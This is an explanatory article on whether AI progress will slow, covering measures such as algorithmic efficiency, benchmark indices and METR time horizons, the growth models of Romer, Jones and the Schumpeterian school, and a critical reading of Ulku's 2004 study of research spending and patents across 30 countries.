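# Will AI progress slow? What economic research on innovation and growth can and cannot show

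## What a slowdown would mean and how it is measured

Economists who study innovation treat research as a form of production that turns people, money and equipment into new ideas. They have found that steady improvement takes ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from that pattern in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which models how artificial intelligence (AI) systems might help to build better AI systems. Some forecasters draw a blunter conclusion from the pattern, arguing that AI progress must slow because research has less-than-proportionate returns.

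Less-than-proportionate returns mean that a fixed research effort produces less and less improvement. AI progress can still keep its pace if research effort grows fast enough to make up the loss, and AI companies have been increasing theirs. AI systems may also take over part of the research, in which case better AI would itself add to the research effort.

### Four meanings of "slowdown"

People use "slowdown" for at least four events: the yearly gains get smaller in absolute terms, the percentage growth rate falls, each unit of research yields less progress, or progress stops.

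Smaller gains and lower growth are easy to run together, and they can disagree. Suppose that some measure of AI performance takes these values:

| Year | Level | Gain over the year | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 210 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 280 | 70 | 33% |

Someone who watches the gains sees progress speeding up. Someone who watches the growth rate sees it drop by a third in two years. Both have read the table correctly. (The disagreement runs in one direction only: if a rising measure gains less each year, its growth rate must fall as well.)

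Progress per unit of research can fall without progress slowing. Economists define research productivity as the proportional growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. If a company doubles its research staff every year while its software improves by a steady 50 percent a year, its research productivity halves every year, but its progress does not slow. A fall in research productivity is therefore not enough to tell us whether the technology will improve more slowly, and a good deal of confusion in this debate comes from treating the two as the same.

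A halt is a much stronger claim than any of these. The growth rate in the table could fall for decades while the level kept rising. A forecaster who predicts zero growth from diminishing returns needs another assumption, such as a hard limit on performance.

In forecasting, "slowdown" is most useful when it means a fall in the percentage growth rate, and forecasters have to specify what is growing. The cost of training a model can fall more slowly while test scores keep rising at the same pace, and the same series of models can form a straight line on one scale and a steepening curve on another.

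### Stocks, flows and elasticities

If a library owns 1,000 books and buys 100 a year, its collection grows by 10 percent in the first year. By the time it holds 2,000 books, the same 100 purchases add only 5 percent. The purchases are a flow, an amount per period, and the collection is a stock, an amount that has built up. When the flow is steady, the stock keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

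Now suppose 5 percent of the books wear out each year, a loss called depreciation. With 1,000 books, the library buys 100 a year and loses 50. With 2,000, it still buys 100 but also loses 100, so the collection stops growing even though the librarian has not cut the budget. Economists build a country's research stock in the same way, by adding up past research spending and writing off a share of the stock each year. This year's spending and the accumulated stock can grow at very different rates, so the distinction matters whenever someone reports that "research" grew by some percentage. In AI, the improvements researchers find this year are a flow that adds to a stock, the efficiency of the best available methods.

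An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If a restaurant kitchen adds 10 percent more cooks, keeps the same number of ovens, and makes about 5 percent more meals, the elasticity of meals to cooks is about 0.5. In symbols, the elasticity of Y to X is (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y), and if Y equals X raised to a power, the elasticity is that power. If the elasticity is 0.5 for any number of cooks, meals are proportional to the square root of the number of cooks, so the kitchen needs four times as many cooks to make twice as many meals.

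The returns here are less than proportionate. Yet if the owner hires 20 percent more cooks every year, the number of meals grows by almost 10 percent a year for as long as the hiring continues. The growth rate falls only when the hiring slows or the elasticity drops, perhaps because cooks have to wait for the ovens.

Past ideas can make new ones easier to find, for example by leading to better instruments, or harder to find, because the easiest ideas have already been discovered. Growth economists therefore model the flow of new ideas as depending on both current research effort and the existing stock of knowledge, with a separate elasticity for each.

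### Where AI progress comes from

Developers improve AI systems in two broad ways, by using more computing power and data or by writing better software, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The study, by the research group Forethought, examines what would happen if AI did its own development.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce one model. A company can increase it by spending more on chips or by using chips that deliver more calculation for the same money. More compute can make a model much more capable even when little else changes. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was essentially a bigger GPT-2, yet it could translate and write working computer code, while GPT-2 mostly produced babble. Data is the text and other examples from which the model learns.

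Software, usually called "algorithms", covers nearly everything else. It includes the network's structure, its training procedure, methods for obtaining good data, and "scaffolding", the programs around a finished model that let it use a web browser or work through a job in steps.

New algorithms depend on researchers to think of them, and most ideas also need experimental compute, which is computing power used to test ideas rather than to train or run a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest into training runs that did not directly contribute to a public product.

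Cunningham and colleagues describe all this as a chain. Researchers and experimental compute, along with whatever research the AI systems can do themselves, produce better algorithms. Algorithms, training compute and data then produce capabilities. A shortage of researchers would hold back algorithms without reducing training compute, while a shortage of chips would limit both training runs and experiments. The chain also separates what goes into research from what comes out of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does the same, with one part on inputs (coding agents, data, human labour and compute), another on the research process and a third on improvements in the models. A company can greatly increase its inputs without getting proportionately better models, and whether that happens is an empirical question.

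### Three measures of progress

Algorithmic efficiency is the measure closest to the research itself. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if a method reaches last year's standard with a third of last year's compute, efficiency has tripled. In one simple version, from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

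The measure's weakness is that it needs a fixed standard and a known amount of compute. Companies have become less open about how much compute they use, and Cunningham and colleagues regard the estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain. A fixed standard also leaves out whatever earlier systems could not do at all. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a helpful conversation. A ratio of compute does not capture what users gained from that change.

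The Epoch Capabilities Index measures what AI models can do by combining scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model. The gap between the two determines the model's expected score through an S-shaped curve. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can estimate difficulty and capability together, and the scale can continue after older tests become too easy to tell models apart.

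The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, but it could have chosen 30 and 50, so it makes no sense to call the later model 15 percent better. The slope is what matters, and Epoch AI reads a steeper line as faster progress and a flatter one as slower. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the third measure in common use. The same models would therefore form a straight line on a chart of the index and an exponential curve on a chart of the horizon. A slowdown that appears as a lower growth rate on other measures would appear on the index as smaller absolute gains.

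The index's main limit is its single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that one number can capture what a model can do. It explicitly states that this assumption is false and was adopted for simplicity. If models improved rapidly in mathematics and not at all in everything else, the index would show some average of the two that depended on which tests Epoch had included.

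The time horizon measures an AI system's capability in hours of human work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the system runs. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast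 and becoming harder to measure.

The same proportional increase in the time horizon can take more improvement at some task lengths than at others, which makes a slowdown harder to identify. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A system that improved at a constant rate would move quickly through the range from 2 to 30 minutes and then seem to slow.

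The estimates are also rough. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of the method, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites an interval of 5 to 66 hours for another model, a range of nearly four doublings, and warns that an apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact. The same could be true of an apparent slowdown. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131.

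Better data would remove some of this noise, but past progress would still not reliably predict a slowdown. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and levels off later, and its early part looks just like an exponential. METR fits an exponential to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and points out that with only the left-hand side of an S-curve to go on, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. An unbroken trend is good evidence that AI progress has not slowed yet, but much weaker evidence about whether it will, so forecasters have to look at what drives that progress.

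### What the evidence has to settle

Whether AI progress slows depends partly on the returns to research, meaning how much a given increase in effort improves AI and whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Economists have the most to offer here because they have measured such returns in whole countries and in single technologies over many decades.

They also need to know how fast the inputs will grow, because low returns with fast-growing inputs can produce faster progress than high returns with inputs that don't grow. In the kitchen, 20 percent more cooks a year kept the number of meals growing, but a town has only so many cooks, and AI companies draw on limited supplies of chips, electricity, money and trained people.

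Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for the case in which AI progress speeds up although human labour, compute and every other outside input stay fixed. This would require AI systems to substitute for whatever input is scarce, and being good at some research tasks may not be enough. If they write code well but choose experiments badly, human judgment still limits progress. If they choose well but the company lacks the chips to run the experiments, a shortage of compute for experiments limits progress instead. Making the systems better researchers would then add little until the company found more chips or a way to learn as much from smaller trials.

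## What growth theory predicts when research effort rises, levels off or stops

Growth economists have a standard equation for how research effort and existing knowledge combine to produce new ideas. Much of their disagreement about whether growth can last is over the value of one exponent in that equation.

### The equation for new ideas

Let A be the stock of knowledge and R the research effort in a given year, counted in people, money or computing for experiments. Then

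new ideas per year = c × R^λ × A^φ

The constant c only sets the scale. The exponents λ (lambda) and φ (phi) are the elasticities of new ideas with respect to research effort and existing knowledge, respectively.

Economists usually assume that λ is between zero and one. Researchers can duplicate each other's work, as when two laboratories race to find the same drug, so doubling the number of researchers tends to produce less than twice as many discoveries.

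The sign of φ is less obvious, because existing knowledge can help or hinder research. In *Growth* (Jones 1998), a short review of the competing models, φ is positive if knowledge helps on balance and negative if it hinders. If the two effects cancel, φ is zero and constant research effort yields a constant number of ideas each year, just as the library buys 100 books a year whatever the size of its collection.

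Call the growth rate of knowledge g. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives

g = c × R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

If φ is less than one, knowledge is in the denominator of the growth rate, so every advance makes the next percentage gain harder. Growth therefore slows under a fixed research effort even when φ is positive, meaning that existing knowledge helps research. With φ at 0.5, a laboratory that knows four times as much as before has twice as many new ideas a year, but they add to a stock four times as large, so its knowledge grows at half the percentage rate.

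### Romer's assumption

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) sets both exponents to one, so the knowledge terms cancel, leaving g = c × R. In this model, a constant number of researchers sustains constant growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Economists call such models fully endogenous.

Romer's argument starts from the idea that any number of people can use the same design at once. A firm that wants to make twice as many disk drives needs a second factory and more workers, but it can use the same design in both factories. Other inventors can also learn from a design. The owner of a patent on a widget can stop them from selling widgets, but not from studying the patent to help them design a "wodget". Every researcher can therefore draw on the whole stock of knowledge. Romer compares two engineers with the same amount of education, one working today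 and the other a century earlier. Today's engineer is more productive because of all the design problems people solved in between.

That is a good argument that φ is greater than zero, but it does not show that φ equals one. Romer's model is linear in both researchers and knowledge, largely for convenience. Linearity in researchers is unimportant to how the model behaves over time, but endless growth depends on linearity in knowledge, which is why Romer wrote that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model."

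If the benefit of knowledge to research tapered off, growth in the model would slow, partly because skilled people would move from research into manufacturing. New designs also raise their productivity in manufacturing, in proportion to A, and their productivity in research would no longer keep up. R would therefore shrink, an effect that the equation alone leaves out.

Romer chose φ = 1 anyway because recent history gave no evidence that research opportunities were diminishing. The choice also made the algebra easier, and assumptions about the very distant future mattered little for explaining how other variables affect growth, which was Romer's aim. Whether opportunities were diminishing was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not resolve. The economist Hulya Ulku later tested Romer's version on data from 30 countries. The 1990 model therefore does not prove that research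 can sustain growth indefinitely, because it assumes so from the start.

The model also has what economists call a scale effect. Growth depends on the amount of research, so an economy with more researchers should grow faster even if they make up the same share of its workforce. Romer highlighted the implication that two identical countries that joined their markets would grow faster than either would alone. A large population does not produce growth by itself, because the effect depends on the stock of trained people.

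Romer held population and the total stock of training constant, which hid a problem. If a country's research workforce keeps growing, g = c × R implies that its growth rate keeps rising.

### Jones's objection

Growth in American income per person has not kept speeding up. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) fits a straight trend to the logarithm of income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extends it to 1987. The resulting forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from then until 1987.

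Meanwhile, the number of scientists and engineers in research and development grew rapidly. In the United States it rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, and in Japan from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. If growth were proportional to research effort, American productivity growth would have risen about fivefold. But Jones found that growth in total factor productivity, the output that measured labour and capital do not account for, showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan.

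Annual growth figures are noisy, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in average American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 is wide, from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. Growth could have doubled without the test detecting it, but the test would very likely have detected anything close to a fivefold rise.

Romer's version could still be right if something else was holding growth down, but that drag would have had to increase exponentially for decades, at just the right pace to cancel the increase in research. Jones dismisses this explanation as ad hoc. A better defense is that ideas cross borders, so a country's growth also depends on research done elsewhere. But research effort rose in all four countries, so their combined effort rose too, and Romer's version still predicts faster growth than occurred.

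The objection applies to the twentieth century. The economist Michael Kremer, using estimates that reach back to one million BC, found that growth sped up as population rose over that much longer span. Jones accepts that this record fits Romer's version. It also fits φ below one if population responded to technology, because better tools fed more people and more people had more ideas. Research effort then rises because knowledge rises, and models in which AI systems do the research contain the same kind of loop.

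### Steady growth from rising effort

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, responded to the evidence by modifying Romer's model. Research still generates the growth, but φ is now less than one. To see what this implies, take logarithms of the equation for g:

log g = log c + λ log R − (1 − φ) log A

The rate at which the natural logarithm of a quantity changes is the quantity's proportional growth rate. The constant c does not change, and the growth rate of A is g itself. So

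proportional change in g = λ × (growth rate of R) − (1 − φ) × g

Rising effort pushes the growth rate up. The growth rate also pushes itself down, because knowledge that accumulates quickly soon makes the next percentage gain harder. Growth is steady when the two terms are equal:

g = [λ / (1 − φ)] × (growth rate of R) = r × (growth rate of R)

The ratio r is the returns to research. If λ is 1 and 1 − φ is 3, r is one third. If research effort then grows by 6 percent a year, the steady growth rate of knowledge is one third of that, or 2 percent. If knowledge were growing at 3 percent, the upward push would be 6 and the downward push 9, so growth would slow. At 1 percent, the pushes would be 6 and 3, so growth would speed up. Growth therefore moves towards 2 percent from either side and stays there.

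All this time, research productivity falls by about 6 percent a year, yet growth does not slow.

A one-off increase in research effort raises growth only temporarily. If a government doubled the number of researchers overnight and the number then kept growing by 6 percent a year, growth in knowledge would jump from 2 to 4 percent, drop below 2.7 percent within 12 years and eventually return to 2. Knowledge would stay about 26 percent higher than without the increase. For the same reason, a permanent subsidy for research raises only the level of income in Jones's model, whereas in Romer's it raises the long-run growth rate.

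Jones argues that, in the very long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population they come from. With λ equal to one, the steady growth rate is therefore n / (1 − φ), where n is the rate of population growth. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because companies and governments decide how much research to do, yet lasting growth needs research effort that keeps growing. If the population stopped growing, exponential growth in income per person could not last.

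Rich countries have also increased research effort by moving a larger share of their workers into research. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers in research and development roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, from about 0.25 percent to more than 0.75 percent. That rise alone added roughly 2.6 percentage points a year to the growth of research effort. But the share cannot keep tripling. When it levels off, research effort grows only as fast as the workforce, and the steady growth rate falls in proportion.

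The slowdown would be gradual. If the growth of research effort in the example dropped from 6 to 3 percent, growth in knowledge would fall from 2 percent towards 1 percent, but it would still be about 1.3 percent after 23 years. Someone who looked for the effect after five years could easily conclude there was none.

Population limits the number of researchers more directly than it limits their budgets. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models research that uses both people and money, with the money coming from a fixed share of output. More knowledge raises output, and higher output pays for more research. Knowledge can therefore help research indirectly even if its direct effect is to make new ideas harder to find. In the model, this feedback increases the long-run growth that each percent of population growth produces, but it isn't strong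 enough to sustain growth without population growth.

### Frozen research effort

If research effort stops growing, the first term in the equation for the change in g disappears:

proportional change in g = −(1 − φ) × g

What happens next depends on φ, and Cunningham and colleagues apply the same three cases to AI algorithms. With φ below one, growth falls as knowledge accumulates. With φ at exactly one, growth stays constant, as in Romer's model. They call this case a knife-edge, since a small departure in either direction changes the outcome. (It also depends on effort staying frozen. If φ is one and research effort keeps growing, growth accelerates without limit, which is the prediction that Jones tested.)

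With φ above one, growth speeds up even if research effort stays constant. If growth starts at 2 percent a year and φ is 1.5, the growth rate doubles after 50 years and becomes infinite after 100. No real technology can grow infinitely fast, so φ would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that an acceleration need not last, because the elasticities may change.

For φ below one, the path of growth has a simple formula. The proportional change in g is −(1 − φ)g, so g itself changes by −(1 − φ)g² a year. It is easier to follow the reciprocal, 1/g, whose rate of change is minus the rate of change of g, divided by g². The g² cancels, and 1/g rises by 1 − φ every year. If growth starts at g0, then after t years

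1/g = 1/g0 + (1 − φ)t

and therefore

g = g0 / (1 + (1 − φ) g0 t)

Growth has halved when (1 − φ) g0 t reaches one, which takes 1 / ((1 − φ) g0) years.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the growth of labour-augmenting technology, which makes each worker more productive, at about 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. If growth starts at that rate and 1 − φ is again 3, the growth rate halves after 1 / (3 × 0.02) years, or about 17. The table shows the same economy over a longer period.

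| Years after effort freezes | Growth rate | Knowledge | Knowledge if growth had stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| 17 | 1% | 126 | about 140 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 159 | about 270 |
| 117 | 0.25% | 200 | about 1,000 |

Holding research effort constant slows growth greatly but does not stop it. Each halving of the growth rate takes twice as long as the one before. Knowledge doubles in 117 years and would double again after another nine centuries or so. In this equation, growth stops only if research effort, R, falls to zero, because there are then no new ideas.

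Growth would eventually stop if old knowledge also became obsolete. In the model of Le Van and colleagues, some of the knowledge stock becomes useless each period. If research effort were frozen and φ were below one, the stock would grow only until new ideas just replaced those lost.

If existing knowledge hinders research strongly enough, the stock of knowledge can cycle around its long-run path. When the stock rises above that path, there are too few new ideas to replace those that become obsolete, so it shrinks. Discoveries then become easier, and the stock overshoots again. Le Van and colleagues present the parameter values behind their more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, not as estimates, so the cycles are a theoretical possibility and not a basis for a forecast.

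The formula for the halving time contains φ but not r, so an estimate of r alone is not enough to calculate it. For example, one economy could have a λ of 1 and a 1 − φ of 3, and another a λ of 0.5 and a 1 − φ of 1.5. Both have an r of one third. If research effort grows by 6 percent a year in each, both grow steadily at 2 percent, and nobody could tell them apart from their growth rates. If research effort is then held constant in both, growth halves after about 17 years in the first economy and 33 in the second. An estimate of r can indicate where growth will settle for a given growth of effort, but a forecaster also needs to know λ or φ separately to predict how fast it gets there.

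Growth also slows sooner when it starts from a higher rate. If a technology improved by 20 percent a year and 1 − φ were again 3, holding research effort constant would halve its growth rate in under two years. AI algorithms have been improving considerably faster than that, so the effect of a given value of φ would be visible much sooner in AI than in national statistics.

### More researchers on more products

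Jones's data are strong evidence against g = c × R for a whole economy, but they do not by themselves show that φ is below one. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt offered another interpretation of the data in their 1998 book *Endogenous Growth Theory*, and several other economists reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Economists call this approach Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as a process in which new products drive out old ones.

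*Growth with Quality-Improving Innovations* (Aghion and Howitt, 2004) describes an economy with many products, each with its own researchers trying to improve it by a fixed factor. Growth equals how often they succeed times the size of each improvement. If the researchers on a typical product have a one in ten chance each year of making it 20 percent better, productivity grows by 2 percent a year. That chance depends on the amount of research on that product, not on the economy's total research.

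If the population doubles and the number of products doubles with it, twice as many researchers work on twice as many products. Each product gets the same attention as before, and growth stays at 2 percent. A simple version is g = c × R / M, where M is the number of products. Here φ is still one, and growth depends on research effort per product. A fivefold rise in American researchers without faster growth is consistent with this theory if they were working on five times as many products.

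Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, uses contraceptives to show how a growing variety of products can spread research more thinly. More types of contraceptive make the average consumer better off, but each type needs its own research to keep improving. A larger market can then support more research without any increase in growth, and growth may even fall. Howitt (1999), in *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing*, concentrates on incentives. As a population grows, the reward for any one innovation should grow with the number of customers and draw more research towards it. New products split up the demand, which keeps that reward from growing.

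While research effort is rising, the Schumpeterian theory and Jones's can both account for steady growth. They disagree about what happens when it levels off. In Jones's model growth fades. In the Schumpeterian one it carries on, so long as the number of products levels off too. (If products kept multiplying while the number of researchers stayed the same, each product would get less research and growth would decline.)

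Research effort can mean people or money, so "levels off" is ambiguous. Aghion and Howitt measure it as spending, adjusted for a "fishing-out" effect that makes each improvement harder than the last. Spending keeps up with this difficulty if it stays a constant share of a growing economy, but even in their model, growth would slow if real research spending were frozen.

In their worked example, the chance of success rises with the square root of spending, so λ and φ both equal one half when the number of products is fixed. That makes r equal to one, so knowledge grows as fast as spending. Spending also grows as fast as knowledge, because it is a share of output, so growth can continue indefinitely even though φ is well below one.

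Jones objects that the Schumpeterian result depends on a coincidence. Suppose that the number of products is proportional to population raised to the power β (beta). If β is below one, the number of products grows more slowly than population, so research per product and growth both keep rising, which is the prediction the data had already contradicted. If β is above one, research per product falls and improvement within each product fades toward zero, leaving only the benefit of having more products to choose from, which grows in proportion to population. Avoiding both outcomes requires both β and φ to equal exactly one.

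This is a serious criticism of any claim about growth that lasts forever, but it has less force against a forecast for the next few decades. With φ at 0.95, growth that starts at 2 percent would take 1,000 years to halve if research effort stayed constant, and Jones grants that models with φ = 1 should fit the data reasonably well if the true value is close to one. Forecasters therefore need to know whether φ is nearer to 0.95 or to −2, but not whether it is exactly one.

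National totals for research and growth don't reliably show whether ideas are getting harder to find. Economists would expect steady growth alongside rising research if they are, but also if researchers are spreading out over more products. Later statistical work tries to separate the two explanations by comparing countries over time. Researchers can also study a single technology, such as the computer chip, where a growing number of products elsewhere in the economy cannot explain why improvement takes more research than it used to.

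## Ulku's 2004 study of research spending, patents and income in 30 countries

Ulku (2004), in *R&D, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, tested Romer's model on data from 30 countries. In rich countries with large economies, more research led to more patents, but less than proportionally. Ulku concluded from this that innovation cannot raise growth permanently. The patent finding holds up fairly well, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because whether growth lasts depends on φ, the elasticity of new ideas with respect to existing knowledge. Ulku mainly tested λ, the elasticity with respect to research effort.

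### Counting ideas and research

The data run from 1981 to 1997 and cover 20 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and 10 others, including Brazil, India and Singapore. Ulku measured innovation by how many manufacturing patent applications each country's inventors filed in the United States. The US office treats all applicants alike, while patents from different national offices may not represent comparable inventions because the offices' rules differ. Ulku counted applications rather than granted patents because approval can take years.

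Patents are still a rough measure of new ideas. Companies patent only some of their inventions, and a patent on a minor improvement counts as much as one on a breakthrough. The number of US applications also depends on how much a country's inventors care about the American market. Iceland, Norway and Finland each spent about $440 per person a year on research, but their inventors filed 15, 29 and 64 applications per million people. Canada spent about $300 and filed 68. Ulku tried to correct for such differences by accounting for each country's trade with the United States.

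The sample does not include the United States or Germany, so the group Ulku labels "G-7" has five members: Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom.

Ulku measured research by each country's research stock, which is this year's spending plus 80 percent of last year's stock. A country that spends a steady $1 billion a year ends up with a stock of $5 billion. If it then doubled its budget permanently, the stock would be only 20 percent larger after one year and 67 percent larger after five. Doubling a research stock therefore takes much more than doubling a budget for a year. Ulku divided both patents and research stocks by the number of workers, so that large countries would not dominate just because of their size.

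### The two estimators

Switzerland spent about 17 times as much per person on research as Portugal, and its inventors filed well over a hundred times as many patent applications per person. Patent applications may rise more than proportionately with research spending, but the gap could also come from differences in the two countries' industries, universities or export markets.

A fixed-effects estimator avoids this problem by comparing each country only with itself. If Switzerland files more patents than its average in years when its research stock is above its average, the estimator attributes the difference to research. Anything about Switzerland that stayed the same over the 17 years doesn't affect the estimate. Ulku also controlled for whatever affected all the countries in the same year, such as a worldwide recession.

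Two problems remain. Inventions can raise research spending, because a company with a good run of inventions has more money for research. A country that files many patent applications one year also tends to file many the next. Adding last year's patents to a fixed-effects regression allows for this but biases the results.

The economists Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond designed their estimator for such cases. It uses year-to-year changes, so a country's permanent traits cancel out, and it includes the previous year's change in patents as one of the explanations for this year's. But if inventors were lucky last year, last year's change will look large and this year's will look small, whatever the effect of research. The estimator therefore replaces last year's change with a prediction based on patent counts from earlier years, called instruments, which last year's luck could not have affected.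 Ulku gave more weight to these dynamic estimates than to the fixed-effects ones, but noted that using yearly changes discards information.

### How much research raised patents

The table gives the elasticity of patents to the research stock two years earlier for overlapping groups of countries. These regressions cover only 19 OECD countries, because the countries outside the OECD had no research data and Greece had no data on manufacturing imports.

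| Group | Countries | Fixed effects | Arellano-Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| "G-7" | 5 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Large markets | 9 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Small markets | 8 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Higher income | 9 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Lower income | 8 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The large markets are the G-7 plus Australia, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. An elasticity of one would mean that research had what Ulku calls constant returns. Every estimate is well below one, and in the dynamic estimates even the top of the 95 percent confidence interval is below 0.5 in each group.

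Suppose a large-market country doubles its research stock. Two years later, its patents have risen by a factor of 2 to the power 0.231, or about 17 percent. More patents in one year also lead to more in the next. The coefficient on the previous year's patents is 0.576 in this group, so the elasticity rises to 0.231 + 0.576 × 0.231, or 0.364, after another year, and patents are then 29 percent higher than they were at the start. The year after that they are 36 percent higher. Adding up all the later rounds gives a long-run elasticity of

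0.231 / (1 − 0.576) = 0.231 / 0.424 = 0.545

and 2 to the power 0.545 is about 1.46. Patents end up 46 percent higher for twice the research stock. To double its patents, the country would need about 3.6 times as much.

The same calculation gives a long-run elasticity of 0.48 for the G-7 group. Both figures are fairly close to the fixed-effects estimates of about 0.4, so the two methods disagree less than they appear to in the table. The fixed-effects regressions leave out the previous year's patents, so their coefficients probably also include some of the delayed effect.

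Ulku infers that only the large-market countries can increase innovation by investing in research. The data are too noisy to show that. In small markets the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.34, which includes the large-market estimate of 0.23. Research may work just as well in Denmark as in France. (Ulku did run a test that rejected identical coefficients across the groups, but it covered all the variables together and not research alone.)

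The strong result for lower-income countries is less surprising given that "lower income" here is relative to other OECD members. Five of the countries, Australia, Canada, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, are large markets. When Ulku split the group, those five had an elasticity of 0.51, while the other three, Ireland, New Zealand and Portugal, had a negative elasticity that was not significant. Ulku took this as further evidence that market size matters, since a successful invention earns more where there are more customers. The evidence is weak, as Ulku acknowledges, because one half of the comparison has only three countries.

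In most of the groups where research had no clear effect, patents rose with the share of imports in a country's manufacturing trade. Ulku suggests that these countries draw on foreign know-how instead of doing their own research. This is reasonable, since imported machines and components carry other people's designs, but the estimates are hard to believe. In the higher-income group, the elasticity is 4.2, so a 10 percent increase in the import share would go with roughly 50 percent more patents. Ulku also tried several other measures of borrowed technology, including foreign investment and other countries' research weighted by trade, and none had a significant effect. With so many measures tried, there is a serious possibility that the import result is due to chance.

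### From patents to income

Ulku then used all 30 countries to estimate how income per worker depends on a country's patent stock, investment, schooling, openness to trade and the risk that its government seizes property. Ulku calculated the patent stock with the same 20 percent depreciation. In the dynamic estimates, a 1 percent larger patent stock raises income per worker by about 0.04 to 0.06 percent in most groups of countries, inside and outside the OECD. At the midpoint of 0.05 percent, doubling the patent stock would raise income per worker by about 3.5 percent.

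The G-7 group is an exception. Its elasticity is 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, so in these five countries research raised patents but patents did not measurably raise income. Ulku suspects that the group is too small. The wider large-market group shows both links. Together they imply that doubling the research stock eventually raises patents by 46 percent, which raises income per worker by about 2 percent at first and 3.5 percent once delayed effects are included.

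That seems a small effect for twice as much research. Part of the reason is that patents miss much of what research produces. Another is that countries also benefit from inventions made elsewhere. Ulku controlled for whatever affected all countries in the same year, which removed any benefit they shared equally.

Romer's theory also implies that new ideas raise total factor productivity. Ulku found this effect only in the non-OECD countries. For the OECD countries, the regression failed a statistical check, and Ulku treated the result as inconclusive.

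### Whether diminishing returns rule out lasting growth

Ulku argues that research without constant returns can raise growth only for a while, as investment in machines does. In the notation used here, Ulku's starting equation is

new ideas per year = c × R^λ × A

The exponent on knowledge is already one, as Romer assumed, so dividing by A gives a growth rate of c × R^λ. Whatever the value of λ, this rate stays constant as long as research effort does. If λ is 0.231, doubling research effort permanently raises the growth rate by 17 percent, say from 2 percent a year to 2.35. Diminishing returns mean that faster growth takes disproportionately more research effort, but they don't make growth slow down over time.

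Growth can also fade when research effort has constant returns, if φ is below one, so the test of λ cannot show whether growth will fade.

Ulku partly concedes this at the end of the paper, citing Aghion and Howitt. Models of this kind can still explain long-term growth even if research has diminishing returns, as long as there are constant returns to the things an economy accumulates, such as capital and knowledge. That condition concerns φ, and it greatly weakens the earlier conclusion.

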